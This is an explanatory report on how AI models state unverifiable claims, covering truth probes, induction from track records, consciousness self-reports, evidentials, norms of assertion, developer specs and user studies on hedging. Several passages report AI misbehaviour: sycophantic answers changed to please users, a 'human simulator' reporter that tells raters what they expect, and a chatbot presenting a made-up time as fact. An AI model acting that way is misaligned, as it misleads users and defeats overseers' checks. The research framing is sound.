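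Several studies score a probe by the chance that it rates a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including definitions, facts about fictional worlds and everyday ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but the same probes scored only about 0.55 at detecting answers that the model had changed to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds together did detect these answers, so the model's activations contained the information, but finding it required labelled examples of such changed answers.

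Ying and colleagues could predict almost perfectly how well a probe would work on a new kind of claim by measuring how similar it was to a probe trained on that kind. But training the second probe also requires labels, so the method cannot predict how a probe will do on claims that nobody can label.

Probes are also less reliable on harder claims. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that probes were reliable mainly for recalled facts, such as that Paris is in France. They broke down when the model had to work out and store intermediate results, as with the claim that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. The models tested had at most 9 billion weights, and larger ones may do some of this work in a single step. The paper also reports that the probes in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) carried over well to simple logical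 variants of a statement but less well to harder sets of questions.

A probe can find information that is missing from a model's answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a small Qwen model answered yes in all 1,200 tests of whether a conclusion followed from its premises, so it was right exactly half the time. A probe on the model's activations scored 0.964, even on forms of argument the probe had not been trained on. The researchers could tell that the probe had worked because they knew which arguments were valid.

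Nobody can measure a probe's accuracy on claims without known answers, but researchers can test whether it becomes less confident about them. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that mixed solutions to maths problems with political claims about how things ought to be. It covered methods that use no labels and methods trained on easy labelled examples. A good method should rate the maths solutions very high or very low and the political claims in between. All the methods were about as confident about politics as about maths, including some that scored above 0.8 on the maths.

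In another test, the methods had to judge whether public statements were factually correct, but nearly all of them sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Some results were better: a probe trained only on number comparisons scored 0.87 at telling safe computer commands from malicious ones in a model with 70 billion weights, though only 0.67 in a smaller model. Canavan and colleagues warn that without labels, nobody would know which kind of result they had.

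The overconfidence may be partly because most probes have only two possible answers. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained a probe with a third answer, "neither", for claims that a model has too little information to judge. They tested 16 models on statements about invented things, such as a city called Staakess, and found a signal distinct from those for true and false. This signal might not appear for the coin that somebody has spent, because "The coin came up heads" contains only familiar words. The invented names are unfamiliar to the model, and familiarity alone can change how a model responds.

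### From a good record to the rest

People who trust a model on claims they cannot check usually rely on an argument like this:

1. The model has usually been right about the claims that people have checked.
2. Its unchecked claims are like the checked ones in whatever made it right.
3. Therefore it is probably right about most of its unchecked claims too.

The second premise is easiest to defend for claims that can be checked but take a lot of work to check. Suppose a model dates the deaths of 10,000 obscure bishops, and historians check 100 of the dates at random and find 90 right. The margin of error is about twice √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or six percentage points, so the model probably got between 84% and 96% of all the dates right. The historians don't have to understand how the model works to make this estimate, because they chose which dates to check at random. If they had instead checked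 the 100 bishops who have encyclopedia entries, they would have learned little about the model's accuracy on the others, who probably appear less often in the training text.

A forecaster's record includes only forecasts that have already come due, most of them short-term, so it is not a random sample of the future. A year of accurate next-day weather forecasts is strong evidence about tomorrow's forecast but weak evidence about a forecast for 2050, which depends on different things and which the forecaster has had no chance to correct. The forecasts in the record must also have been made without knowledge of the outcome. If a model "predicts" an election held before its training cutoff, it may be reproducing a result from its training data.

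When nobody can check a claim, it matters whether information about the subject could have reached the model. No information about how the coin landed reached the model before or after the coin was spent, so the model should give heads a credence of 0.5, even if it has a good record on other subjects. Nobody can check what Napoleon thought on a particular night either, but his letters and conversations from that week might support a guess.

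Even if the model has the information, the argument can fail, as the diamond example shows. The direct translator and the human simulator have the same perfect record on everything people can check. Someone who starts out thinking the two are equally likely should still think so after a thousand correct answers, because both reporters were certain to give them. The record does rule out a reporter that answers at random.

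Nelson Goodman described the same difficulty in 1955. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both descriptions, but if all emeralds are grue, the rest are blue. Goodman thought we should expect green emeralds because people have long used "green" successfully in predictions. This does not help with a network, because its answers depend on what its training happened to favour, not on which of our words have worked well.

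Researchers could get better evidence from cases where the raters were wrong and the truth can be found out. They could hide a second camera in the vault and keep its footage from the people who train the reporter, or ask a model about matters on which experts were later proved wrong. If a reporter repeatedly answered correctly where the raters would have been wrong, it would be hard to explain as a human simulator. Researchers would still need the second premise to apply the result to claims that nobody can check, but they would have much better evidence for it.

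### Reports of conscious experience

A being has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that being, for instance when it sees red or feels pain. Nobody can check a model's statement that it has or lacks such experience, because there is no agreed test for consciousness in machines.

A language model's statement that it feels something is weak evidence that it does, because the model learned from text in which people constantly describe their pains, moods and sensations. A network trained to predict that text will produce fluent first-person descriptions of experience whether or not it has any. If a model would output "I feel curious" with a probability of 0.9 whether or not it were conscious, that output should not change anyone's estimate of the probability that it is conscious.

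Children also learn the word "pain" from other people. But a parent usually teaches it when the child has fallen over, so the child learns to connect the word with a state of their own. Ordinary training text was written before the model existed, by people describing their own states, so it doesn't teach the model to connect the word with any state of its own.

Developers then train assistants on how to describe themselves. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) traced statements about consciousness through the training data of two model families and followed the models' behaviour across 66 saved versions from early training and three stages of later training. It concludes that the objection applies equally to denials, since a model's statement that it is not conscious is no evidence if developers trained it to say so. When the researchers removed the formatting that marks a conversation with an assistant,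 most of this trained self-description disappeared.

Researchers who think such reports are worth testing can reply that a fixed habit would not explain how the reports vary. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes prompts that led models from three families to focus on their own focusing. The models then reported experience, though they denied it in control conditions, and newer and larger models generally reported it more often. These results rule out the idea that models simply repeat one trained answer, but the models could still be imitating their training text, which includes a great deal of writing about meditation. One model's description of "pure focus directed solely at itself" would fit well there. Imitation could also explain why larger models reported experience more often, since they are better at imitating.

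Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed a more direct answer, which is to keep a system from learning what people say about consciousness and then see whether it comes up with the idea itself. For a language model, that would mean removing philosophy as well as most novels, diaries and medical advice from the training text.

Ethan Perez and Robert Long suggested in 2023 that researchers could train models to answer questions about themselves whose answers are already known, while avoiding training that pushes them towards any particular answer about consciousness. If the models learned to report their internal states accurately, they might also answer accurately when asked about experience. Researchers could also test whether the reports stay consistent and match what is happening inside the network.

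This would make self-reports better evidence than they are now, but researchers would again be using checked claims to support unchecked ones. The injection experiments suggest that models are still poor at reporting the states that researchers can check. Even a model that became good at this might have learned to state what researchers would find if they examined its network. Researchers could not distinguish that model from one that reports its own states by asking questions with known answers, and if they asked whether it is conscious, it would give their own best guess.

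## What "I know" and "I believe" convey

An assistant can say that it knows something, say that it believes it, or simply state it, and users draw different conclusions from each. In the conversation about Napoleon, the user wanted the assistant to say "I believe he died on Saint Helena" instead of "I know he died on Saint Helena". Most philosophers think that knowing something includes believing it, so an assistant that knows where Napoleon died would be telling the truth if it said "I believe". But people who hear "I believe" usually conclude that the speaker has doubts.

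*Assertion is Weak* (Mandelkern and Dorst, 2022) explains this by what the speaker could have said instead. "I think" and "I know" fit the same place in a sentence, and "I know" is stronger, so a listener who hears "I think" assumes that the speaker had a reason to avoid the stronger verb. In the same way, someone who admits to eating some of the biscuits suggests that they left a few. This is also why it is odd to ask someone who watched a match, "Who do you think won?" The plain sentence "Napoleon died on Saint Helena" does not suggest doubt in this way.

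Saying "I believe" can hint that the speaker does not know, but the hint is not part of what "believe" means, because the speaker can take it back by saying "I believe it, and in fact I know it." The philosopher John Turri, in *Evidence and Argument*, cites research in which young children used "I think" to soften a statement and "I know" to strengthen it.

Because "know" is factive, "I know he died in 1821" would be false if historians had the year of Napoleon's death wrong. "I believe he died in 1821" could still correctly report the speaker's opinion, which makes the user's wording look more cautious. But both sentences also describe the assistant. If language models have no beliefs, an assistant that says either "I believe" or "I know" makes a false statement about itself. Only the plain sentence "He died in 1821" would be true on every account of what models are.

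### Marking where a claim came from

The user's complaint was about the assistant's source. English speakers can mention a source with words such as "reportedly" or "I saw", but they can also leave it out. Some other languages build the source into their grammar with an **evidential**, a word or ending that marks the speaker's basis for a claim.

Turkish has two endings for past events, which linguists write as -DI and -mIş, with capitals for the sounds that change to fit the word. "Ahmet Ali'yi gördü" means that Ahmet saw Ali, and usually suggests that the speaker witnessed it. "Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş" means that he apparently or reportedly did, so the speaker heard about it or worked it out. Linguists disagree about whether -DI itself means that the speaker was a witness. It may be an ordinary past tense that listeners interpret this way in suitable contexts.

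The source of a belief does not determine how confident a person is in it. People are certain of their date of birth, which they know from hearsay, but may doubt that the figure they saw across a foggy street was a friend. A Turkish historian can write that Napoleon died, "öldü", with the -DI ending, without having witnessed his death.

In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) tested how the two interact by asking 75 native speakers to complete sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water …" and "According to the lady next door, the water …". Both sentences report hearsay, so if the endings marked only the source, people should have used -DI at the same rate in both. Among completions with -DI or -mIş, 67.7% had -DI when the source was trustworthy and 51.8% when it was not. Speakers seem to choose partly by how far they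 are willing to commit themselves, though they used -DI slightly more often than -mIş even when the source was untrustworthy.

The researchers gave 200 sentences of this kind to ten language models, none with more than about 32 billion weights. When the models completed the sentences freely, Gemma-3-27B used -DI in 98.5% of its usable answers for trustworthy sources and 88.9% for the others. People shifted in the same direction, but by more. Orbita shifted in the opposite direction, using -DI in 67.5% of its usable answers for trustworthy sources and 81.5% for the others. Several models rarely produced either ending.

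In another version, the models only had to choose between the two forms. Karakaş and Şimşek counted -DI as correct for a trustworthy source and -mIş for an untrustworthy one. Most models scored between 50% and 58%, and guessing would score 50%. But people's completions would score only 58% by this rule, because they often used -DI for both. The best model, a Turkish version of Gemma 2, matched that score, and its use of -DI shifted by 16 percentage points between the two kinds of source, about as much as people's did. With one answer per sentence, this shift was not statistically reliable once the researchers corrected for testing several models.

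The models' choices also depended on the format of the task, which is better evidence of a weakness. For trustworthy sources, the same version of Gemma 2 used -DI 99% of the time when it wrote the word itself and 60% of the time when it picked from two options. The choice of ending matters because an assistant that writes in Turkish must make it often. If it used -mIş for everything it had not witnessed, Napoleon's death would sound like a rumour. Saying "I believe" before every fact has much the same effect in English.

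### Banks, cheques and the standard for "know"

Even people with the same evidence can appropriately say "I know" in one conversation and not in another. The standard example comes from a 1992 paper by Keith DeRose. He and his wife drive to the bank on a Friday afternoon to deposit their pay, see long queues and consider coming back on Saturday. She mentions that many banks close on Saturdays. He replies that he knows this one will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago.

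In a second version, they have written a large cheque that will bounce unless the money is in their account before Monday. His wife points out that banks sometimes change their hours, and asks whether he knows theirs will be open. He has the same evidence and is just as confident as before, but he admits that he does not know and goes in to make sure. In both versions, the bank will be open.

DeRose seems to speak truly both when he says he knows and when he says he doesn't. **Contextualists** such as DeRose conclude that "know" expresses a stricter standard in the second conversation, much as "tall" does when the subject is basketball players. On this view, the two statements do not contradict each other.

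Jason Stanley instead thinks that the meaning of "know" stays the same, but that whether a person knows something depends partly on what they stand to lose if they are wrong. On his view, DeRose knows that the bank will be open when little depends on it, but not when the cheque might bounce.

The two views give different answers when someone else bears the risk. Suppose that a user has written the large cheque and asks an assistant whether the bank will be open. The assistant has only a two-week-old record of the bank's opening hours, and it loses nothing if it is wrong. For a contextualist, the user's worry raises the standard for the whole conversation, so the assistant cannot truly say "I know it will be open". On Stanley's view, the assistant may know, although the user would not know on the same evidence. But having nothing to lose would be a poor reason for the assistant to tell the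 user that it knows. Stanley can reply that the user really wants to find out whether the assistant would know if it had as much to lose as they do.

Contextualism also offers a way to settle the argument about Napoleon. The user stresses that the assistant has never seen anything, which may introduce a standard so strict that "I know he died on Saint Helena" is false in that conversation. But the sentence may still be true by the ordinary standard of a history lesson or a quiz, and the user's argument doesn't show otherwise.

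### What it takes to state something flatly

Assistants usually give answers without "I know" or "I believe" in front. A **norm of assertion** is a rule on what standing a speaker needs in order to do this. Williamson proposed in 2000 that the rule is to assert something only if one knows it. Turri defends this **knowledge norm** with a range of evidence from ordinary conversation:

- A person asked how many quarts are in a litre can reply "Sorry, I don't know". The question was not about them, so the reply makes sense only if lacking knowledge is a reason not to answer.
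- "Do you know what time it is?" works as a way of asking for the time.
- Listeners can challenge nearly any statement with "How do you know?" It is ruder to ask "Do you really know that?", and ruder still to say "You don't know that!"

Lottery cases also support the knowledge norm. Suppose a lottery has been drawn but nobody has announced the result, and a friend tells you that your ticket has lost. You would assume they had heard something. If they had only calculated the odds, you could fairly complain that they shouldn't have said it, even though it was almost certainly true. The norm explains this complaint, since most philosophers deny that the odds alone give knowledge.

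#### Moore's paradox

G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". There is plenty of rain that any given person has no beliefs about, so the sentence could easily be true of the speaker. The problem must lie in asserting it. "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds wrong too, and the knowledge norm gives a neat explanation:

1. To assert the sentence properly, the speaker must know both halves of it.
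2. If the speaker knows that it is raining, the second half is false.
3. Nobody can know a falsehood, so the speaker cannot know both halves.

Some philosophers prefer a **belief norm**, under which speakers should assert only what they believe. This explains the sentence with "believe", because a speaker who follows the norm believes that it is raining, which makes the second half false. The norm does not by itself explain the sentence with "know", because a person without a window can consistently believe both that it is raining and that they don't know it.

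Under a **justification norm**, one should assert only what one has good enough grounds for. In Lackey's version, it must be reasonable for the speaker to believe the claim, and they must assert it at least partly for that reason, but they need not believe it. The teacher who rejects evolution may therefore teach it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a woman on a glass skywalk who has seen the inspection results and crossed safely many times, yet still expects the floor to give way. On Lackey's norm, she could say that the skywalk is safe but that she does not believe it is. This would be one of Moore's sentences, but it would not be absurd.

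#### What people think a speaker should say

Turri also relies on experiments. In one, participants read about Mallory, the manager of a farmers' market, whose employee asks whether avocados contain vitamin K. Nearly all participants thought she should say yes if they were told she knew that avocados contain it, and almost none did if they were told she didn't know. Across these studies, telling participants that the speaker knew the claim multiplied the odds that they would approve of the assertion by nearly 350, which is about the effect of going from 5% approval to 95%. The result held when every version of the story included that Mallory believed the claim, and also when every version included that she had evidence for it.

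In another study, a health department wrongly declares the water at a beach unsafe. Alicia looks at the water and, depending on the version, thinks, is certain or knows that it is safe. Participants agreed that she should tell other swimmers only in the version where she knew. A justification norm could also explain these answers, because readers may take "she knows" to mean that she has good grounds and "she thinks" to mean that she is guessing from the colour of the water. The study is therefore weaker evidence for the knowledge norm than it appears.

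People's judgments about false statements distinguish the norms better. The vast majority thought that a speaker should not make a well-justified assertion that is false. The knowledge norm forbids such assertions, while the belief and justification norms permit them. Critics of the knowledge norm reply that a speaker with excellent evidence has done nothing wrong, as when the citizen who had not heard of the assassination said that Lincoln was President. Defenders answer that he broke the rule but had a good excuse.

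#### The case for weaker standards

Mandelkern and Dorst argue that people often state things they do not know and are not even confident of. For example, John is bringing dinner, and Liam thinks there is a 55% chance that it will be Indian food, with Chinese, Thai and Italian less likely. If asked what John will bring, Liam can say "He'll bring Indian". Or suppose that in an office lottery with 2,000 tickets, Claire has 500 and 1,500 colleagues have one each. Someone asked who will win can answer "It'll be Claire" while only 25% confident that she will. People often prompt such answers by asking "What do you think?", which would be a strange question if answering required knowledge.

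They also reply to each of the main arguments for the knowledge norm. It isn't always appropriate to challenge an assertion by asking how the speaker knows. If Liam first admits that he has no idea and then says "He'll get Indian", the question would be silly. As for Moore's paradox, they imagine a quiz show contestant who says she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War started. The host tells her to guess, and she answers that it started in 1760. Her admission and her answer are both fine, yet she cannot say "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did". The knowledge norm cannot be what makes the combined sentence absurd, because her guess was acceptable even though everyone knew that she didn't know the answer.

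Mandelkern and Dorst argue that nobody has found a way to separate guesses and predictions from assertions without already assuming a strict rule for assertion. This is their reply to anyone who says that guesses and predictions are not assertions and so fall under other rules. On their account, people should say what they believe, but belief is weak too. A speaker balances the risk of being wrong against the value of saying something informative. For example, "John will bring food" is safer than "John will bring Indian", but much less useful.

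Each norm would allow an assistant to state different things without hedging. The table assumes that the assistant has beliefs and that the belief norm is the weak one Mandelkern and Dorst defend.

| Claim and evidence | Knowledge norm | Justification norm | Weak belief norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Napoleon died on Saint Helena in 1821, from many texts | Yes, if the assistant knows it | Yes | Yes |
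| (B) It is raining in Oslo, from a fresh reading by a gauge that happens to be faulty, while it is dry | No | Yes | Yes |
| (C) The user is upset, from a message in capitals, with a credence of 0.53 | No | No | Yes |
| (D) The ticket has lost, from the odds alone | No | Disputed | Yes |
| (E) "I carried the one", when the network did something else | No | Doubtful | Yes, if the assistant believes it |

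It seems wrong for an assistant to tell a user flatly that they are upset when the chance is only 53%, though that figure is close to Liam's 55%. The difference is probably that Liam's friends know he is predicting what someone else will choose, while a user often cannot tell whether an assistant has looked something up, recalled it or picked the most likely option. Mandelkern and Dorst accept that some situations, such as giving evidence under oath, demand more than belief. They could say the same of an assistant that people consult for facts. But an assistant can state a guess in a plain sentence without misleading anyone if it was asked to guess and the user knows this.

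### Whether a model asserts anything

These norms apply to assertions, and some philosophers deny that language models make any. The simplest argument is that asserting something means deciding to say it, which requires beliefs and intentions that models may lack. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller objected in 2020 that a computer can make the same airport announcement as a human employee, with the same function, and that passengers learn the gate number from it in the same way. If the beliefs behind an announcement don't affect how people learn from it, denying that it is an assertion may only be a choice of words.

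Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, start from two requirements for making assertions rather than from beliefs. They argue that anything capable of assertion must produce outputs that have the function of describing how things are, and that the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. The second requirement comes from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. Later training for correctness, or for keeping to the documents it is given, may give a model's outputs a descriptive function, but they conclude that such a model still fails the second requirement.

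A person caught in a falsehood can lose their reputation, which gives them a reason to be more careful next time. Rating an assistant's answer as bad and retraining the model could count as sanctions too, but it is hard to say what the assistant loses, and in ordinary use its weights do not change when a user complains. The sanctions with an obvious effect fall on companies. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Cases like this fit an idea that Butlin and Viebahn also discuss, that people can use AI systems to produce proxy assertions, which are assertions on a human agent's behalf.

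Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present models cannot assert because they cannot cooperate. He treats assertion as a particular way of passing on knowledge, in which the speaker gives their word. Following Paul Grice, he thinks that such conversations depend on cooperation, and that a cooperative speaker must have **discursive respect** for their partner. This is a disposition to take proper account of what the partner wants from the conversation when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. His argument runs as follows:

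1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. To make assertions, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that the most successful human assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So present language models cannot make assertions.

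Most people would question the second step, since developers train assistants to work out what users want and provide it. Almotahari defends the step on moral grounds. If two people are working together and one shows the other discursive respect, the other ought to return it, or they are taking advantage of their partner. So if an assistant had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it the same. He thinks users owe present models no such respect, and concludes that the models cannot have it for their users.

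He can also use this argument to answer the airport example. Someone might say that models make "quasi-assertions", which work like assertions but without the human states of mind. If quasi-assertions depend on cooperation, models cannot make them either. If they don't, they pass on knowledge in a different way from assertions. People may learn from an assistant as they learn the time from a reliable clock, which makes no assertions.

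A critic could accept that the assistant is owed nothing and still think it is disposed to take account of what users want. The duty to return respect seems to depend on the partner being someone others can treat unfairly. If nobody can treat an assistant unfairly, users might owe it nothing even if it reliably takes account of what they want. Almotahari would probably say that this disposition is not respect, but he would then need another reason to think that passing on knowledge by assertion requires respect rather than the disposition alone.

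Users who only want to know whether they can rely on an answer can avoid this dispute by judging the evidence behind the answer, as *The Polite Liar* does. In one of the paper's examples, from October 2024, a commercial model gave a user the time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM. When the user pointed out that it had no access to the time, the model apologised and agreed. A stopped clock is defective even though it has made no promise, and the model's first reply was likewise defective, whether or not it was an assertion, because it presented a made-up time as if the model had read a clock.

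The same approach shows why calibration is not enough. *The Polite Liar* imagines a model that gives 50 answers with an internal confidence of 70% and gets 35 right. The model is perfectly calibrated on those answers, but if it words every one as "The answer is X", users can't tell them from answers it is nearly sure of, and 15 of the 50 will mislead them. For people who accept this approach, the norms of assertion become standards for developers, who must decide what evidence a system should have before they let it state something without qualification.

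### How models handle "I believe"

An assistant also has to understand these words when users say them. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) measures this with a test called KaBLE. In one of its 13 tasks, a user writes "I believe that" followed by a claim, then asks "Do I believe that?" and repeats the claim. The right answer is always yes, because the user has just said so. GPT-4o gave it 98.2% of the time when the claim was true but only 64.4% of the time when it was false. The paper also found that models did not reliably treat "know" as factive, meaning that a claim must be true for someone to know it.

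The published version of the study covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. When the believer was a third person, as in "Mary believes that…", the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6%. They could evidently separate Mary's beliefs from the truth, so lacking a concept of belief does not explain their failure with the user's beliefs.

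*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* attributes much of the failure to models judging whether the claim is true instead of answering the question they were asked. The researchers gave ten open models the same task with 18 expressions in place of "I believe". On average, models did 28 percentage points better on true claims than on false ones with "I believe", 49 points better with "I am certain" and 50 points better with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", they did 14 points better on false claims. This fits the explanation, since a model that only checks the claim would more readily confirm a doubt about something false.

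The models' written reasoning also supported this. In a sample of that reasoning, 42.9% consisted mainly of checking the claim. When the claim was false, answers that followed such checking were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for other answers. The researchers then changed the instructions to test whether checking caused the errors. Across "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", accuracy on false claims was 48.3% with the original instructions, 37.2% when the instructions required the model to check the facts, and 80.7% when they forbade checking.

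So these models could usually do the task once the instructions made it clear. But about a fifth of their answers were still wrong, and the researchers did not test the closed models that most people use. The question is also strange. A person who hears "I believe that London is in France. Do I believe that London is in France?" might well think the speaker wants to be corrected. The mistake is more serious when a patient tells a mental health service what they believe, because the false belief may be what the doctor needs to record.

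#### Testing models on Moore's paradox

Zheng and colleagues tested whether models connect words like "believe" to the act of asserting. They gave 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and told them that someone had sincerely said it. Overall, the models rated these sentences as making less sense than ordinary ones but more sense than outright contradictions, which is also how people rate them. Rephrasing the sentences made little difference, so the models were not just recognising a familiar string of words.

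The models also accepted the sentence more often when Robin was not asserting anything. In one version, a teacher asks pupils to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads out "The side gate is closed" and adds that she doesn't believe it. The share of answers that accepted the sentence rose by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't. For ordinary sentences, the same change of setting raised acceptance by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

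A model could get these results by understanding what asserting something requires of Robin, or by recalling what philosophers have written about Moore's paradox. To tell these apart, the researchers asked each model two kinds of question. One was how likely Robin would be to say a given sentence in each of 12 situations. The other was how likely it was, once she had said the sentence, that she was in each situation. A listener who reasons about the speaker should connect the answers by the rule

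P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation).

If Robin would never say the sentence in some situation, the product is zero, so hearing the sentence should rule that situation out. But the models failed to rule out 27% to 58% of such situations, depending on the model family, when they reasoned before answering, and 2% to 34% when they didn't.

The skywalk case shows the mismatch. Robin has evidence that the skywalk is safe but believes that it isn't. Most of the models said that she would say it is not safe, and would not say "It is safe, but I don't believe that it is". But when told that she had said this, many of them treated the skywalk situation as a possible explanation. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning, which suggests that their judgments came from familiarity with Moore's paradox. Zheng and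 colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about certain sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

They also report that most of the models' predictions about Robin fit a belief norm better than a justification norm. This result is less clear, because they asked what Robin was likely to say, not what she was entitled to say. Someone who is convinced that a skywalk is unsafe will usually say so, whichever norm is correct, so the models may have been describing how people talk. They also asked only about Robin's statements, so a model that answered every question correctly could still say "I know" about things it had guessed.

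## How an assistant should state an unobserved claim

The companies that build assistants have published rules about how their models should express uncertainty, and researchers have studied how people interpret the results.

### What developers ask for

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) asks its assistants to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. An assistant should be more explicit the less sure it is and the more harm a wrong answer could do. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

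The ranking alone doesn't tell an assistant when to hedge, because that depends on how much better each outcome is than the next. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −0.5 and −3 points. (These values are made up.) If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average scores are

- p − 3(1 − p) for stating it flatly, and
- 0.8p − 0.5(1 − p) for hedging it.

The assistant should then state the answer flatly if p is above about 0.93, hedge it if p is between 0.38 and 0.93, and otherwise say it doesn't know. If a mistake could injure someone, a wrong hedged answer might be worth −5 and a wrong flat answer −30, so the assistant should state the answer flatly only if p is above 0.99 and give no answer if p is below 0.86.

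The 2025 version also suggested "I believe", "I think" and "It might be" for a best guess with a decent chance of being wrong. An assistant following this advice would not say "I believe" about Napoleon's death, because it has no such doubt. OpenAI advised against percentages unless someone asks for them.

In one of the document's examples, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. OpenAI approves of an assistant that searches the web and gives an estimate with its date and origin. It rejects the answer that the population "is currently 6,109,644, according to the 2022 national census", which names a source but uses "currently" for an old figure.

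OpenAI has since made two relevant changes to the document. In August 2026, it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. On 29 October, it reorganised the document around five values, as announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

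The October update also removed most of the detailed guidance on style. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that OpenAI now wants style to depend on each user's preferences, language and culture. The phrases suggested in 2025 are therefore better evidence of how OpenAI has approached the problem than of what it asks for today. The approach may have changed little, since *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found the new version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

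Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. Fortune (2026) reported in January that a new version had replaced a 2023 list of principles. In the new version, Anthropic asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, which is close to the belief norm of assertion. Anthropic also asks Claude not to convey a belief with more or less confidence than it has, which the belief norm does not require. Claude must also not create false impressions through technically true statements or misleading implicature, meaning what a sentence suggests without saying it. "I believe Napoleon died on Saint Helena" could break this rule if Claude has no real doubt.

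Anthropic considers it dishonest to be deliberately vague to avoid controversy or placate someone, and calls this "epistemic cowardice". It also says that wishy-washy answers and needless caveats make Claude annoying and less useful. These rules apply only to sincere assertions, so an assistant can name a winner when a user asks it to guess.

Anthropic also asks Claude not to lie about itself or its reasoning. This rule doesn't prevent claim E, "I added 36 and 59 by carrying the one", because a model that says this may have no information about how it added the numbers. To avoid the false statement, a model needs to recognise that it lacks this information, and it can be honest without recognising this.

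### How people read an assistant's wording

In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared users' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned internally to those answers. Participants read answers to exam questions, each with an explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Those who read the model's ordinary explanations overestimated its accuracy and were worse than the internal probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

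Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers, although the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to express the model's internal confidence, participants got better at estimating whether the answers were right. The models therefore had useful information about their own reliability that their usual wording left out. These models are now several generations old, but people may still assume that a longer explanation means a more accurate answer.

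First-person hedges seem to work particularly well. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants trusted it less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seemed to do better because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but…" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

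This result complicates the argument that assistants should avoid "I" because models may have no beliefs or doubts. "I'm not sure" helped people more than a phrase that made no claim about the system's mind, even though it might be literally false. An assistant could avoid the problem by describing its evidence, as in "I found only one source for this", because the truth of that sentence doesn't depend on whether models have beliefs.

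A chatbot's answers can strongly affect users who don't know the answer themselves. Researchers at Milano-Bicocca, the École Normale Supérieure and Sapienza tested this in experiments with more than 3,000 people, according to the Romanian news site HotNews. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always answer "I don't know". Without a chatbot, 44% did so. When participants could see a chatbot's answers, the figure fell to 3%. Participants who saw those answers were a third as accurate as people without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled.

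The researchers deliberately chose a model that got almost every question wrong, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show what happens in ordinary use. Participants may also have had good reason to expect better, since chatbots answer many everyday questions correctly. Still, nearly everyone who would have admitted they didn't know gave an answer instead. According to HotNews, participants even became more confident when the chatbot contradicted what they first thought. An assistant that guesses can therefore mislead people who would otherwise have recognised that they didn't know.

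### Whether the hedges match anything inside the model

Hedges help users only if they appear on the right answers. A hedge is **faithful** if it matches the model's own uncertainty. In 2024, Gal Yona and colleagues proposed measuring this by comparing how decisive an answer sounds with how consistently the model gives it when asked again, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For a single claim,

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − consistency|.

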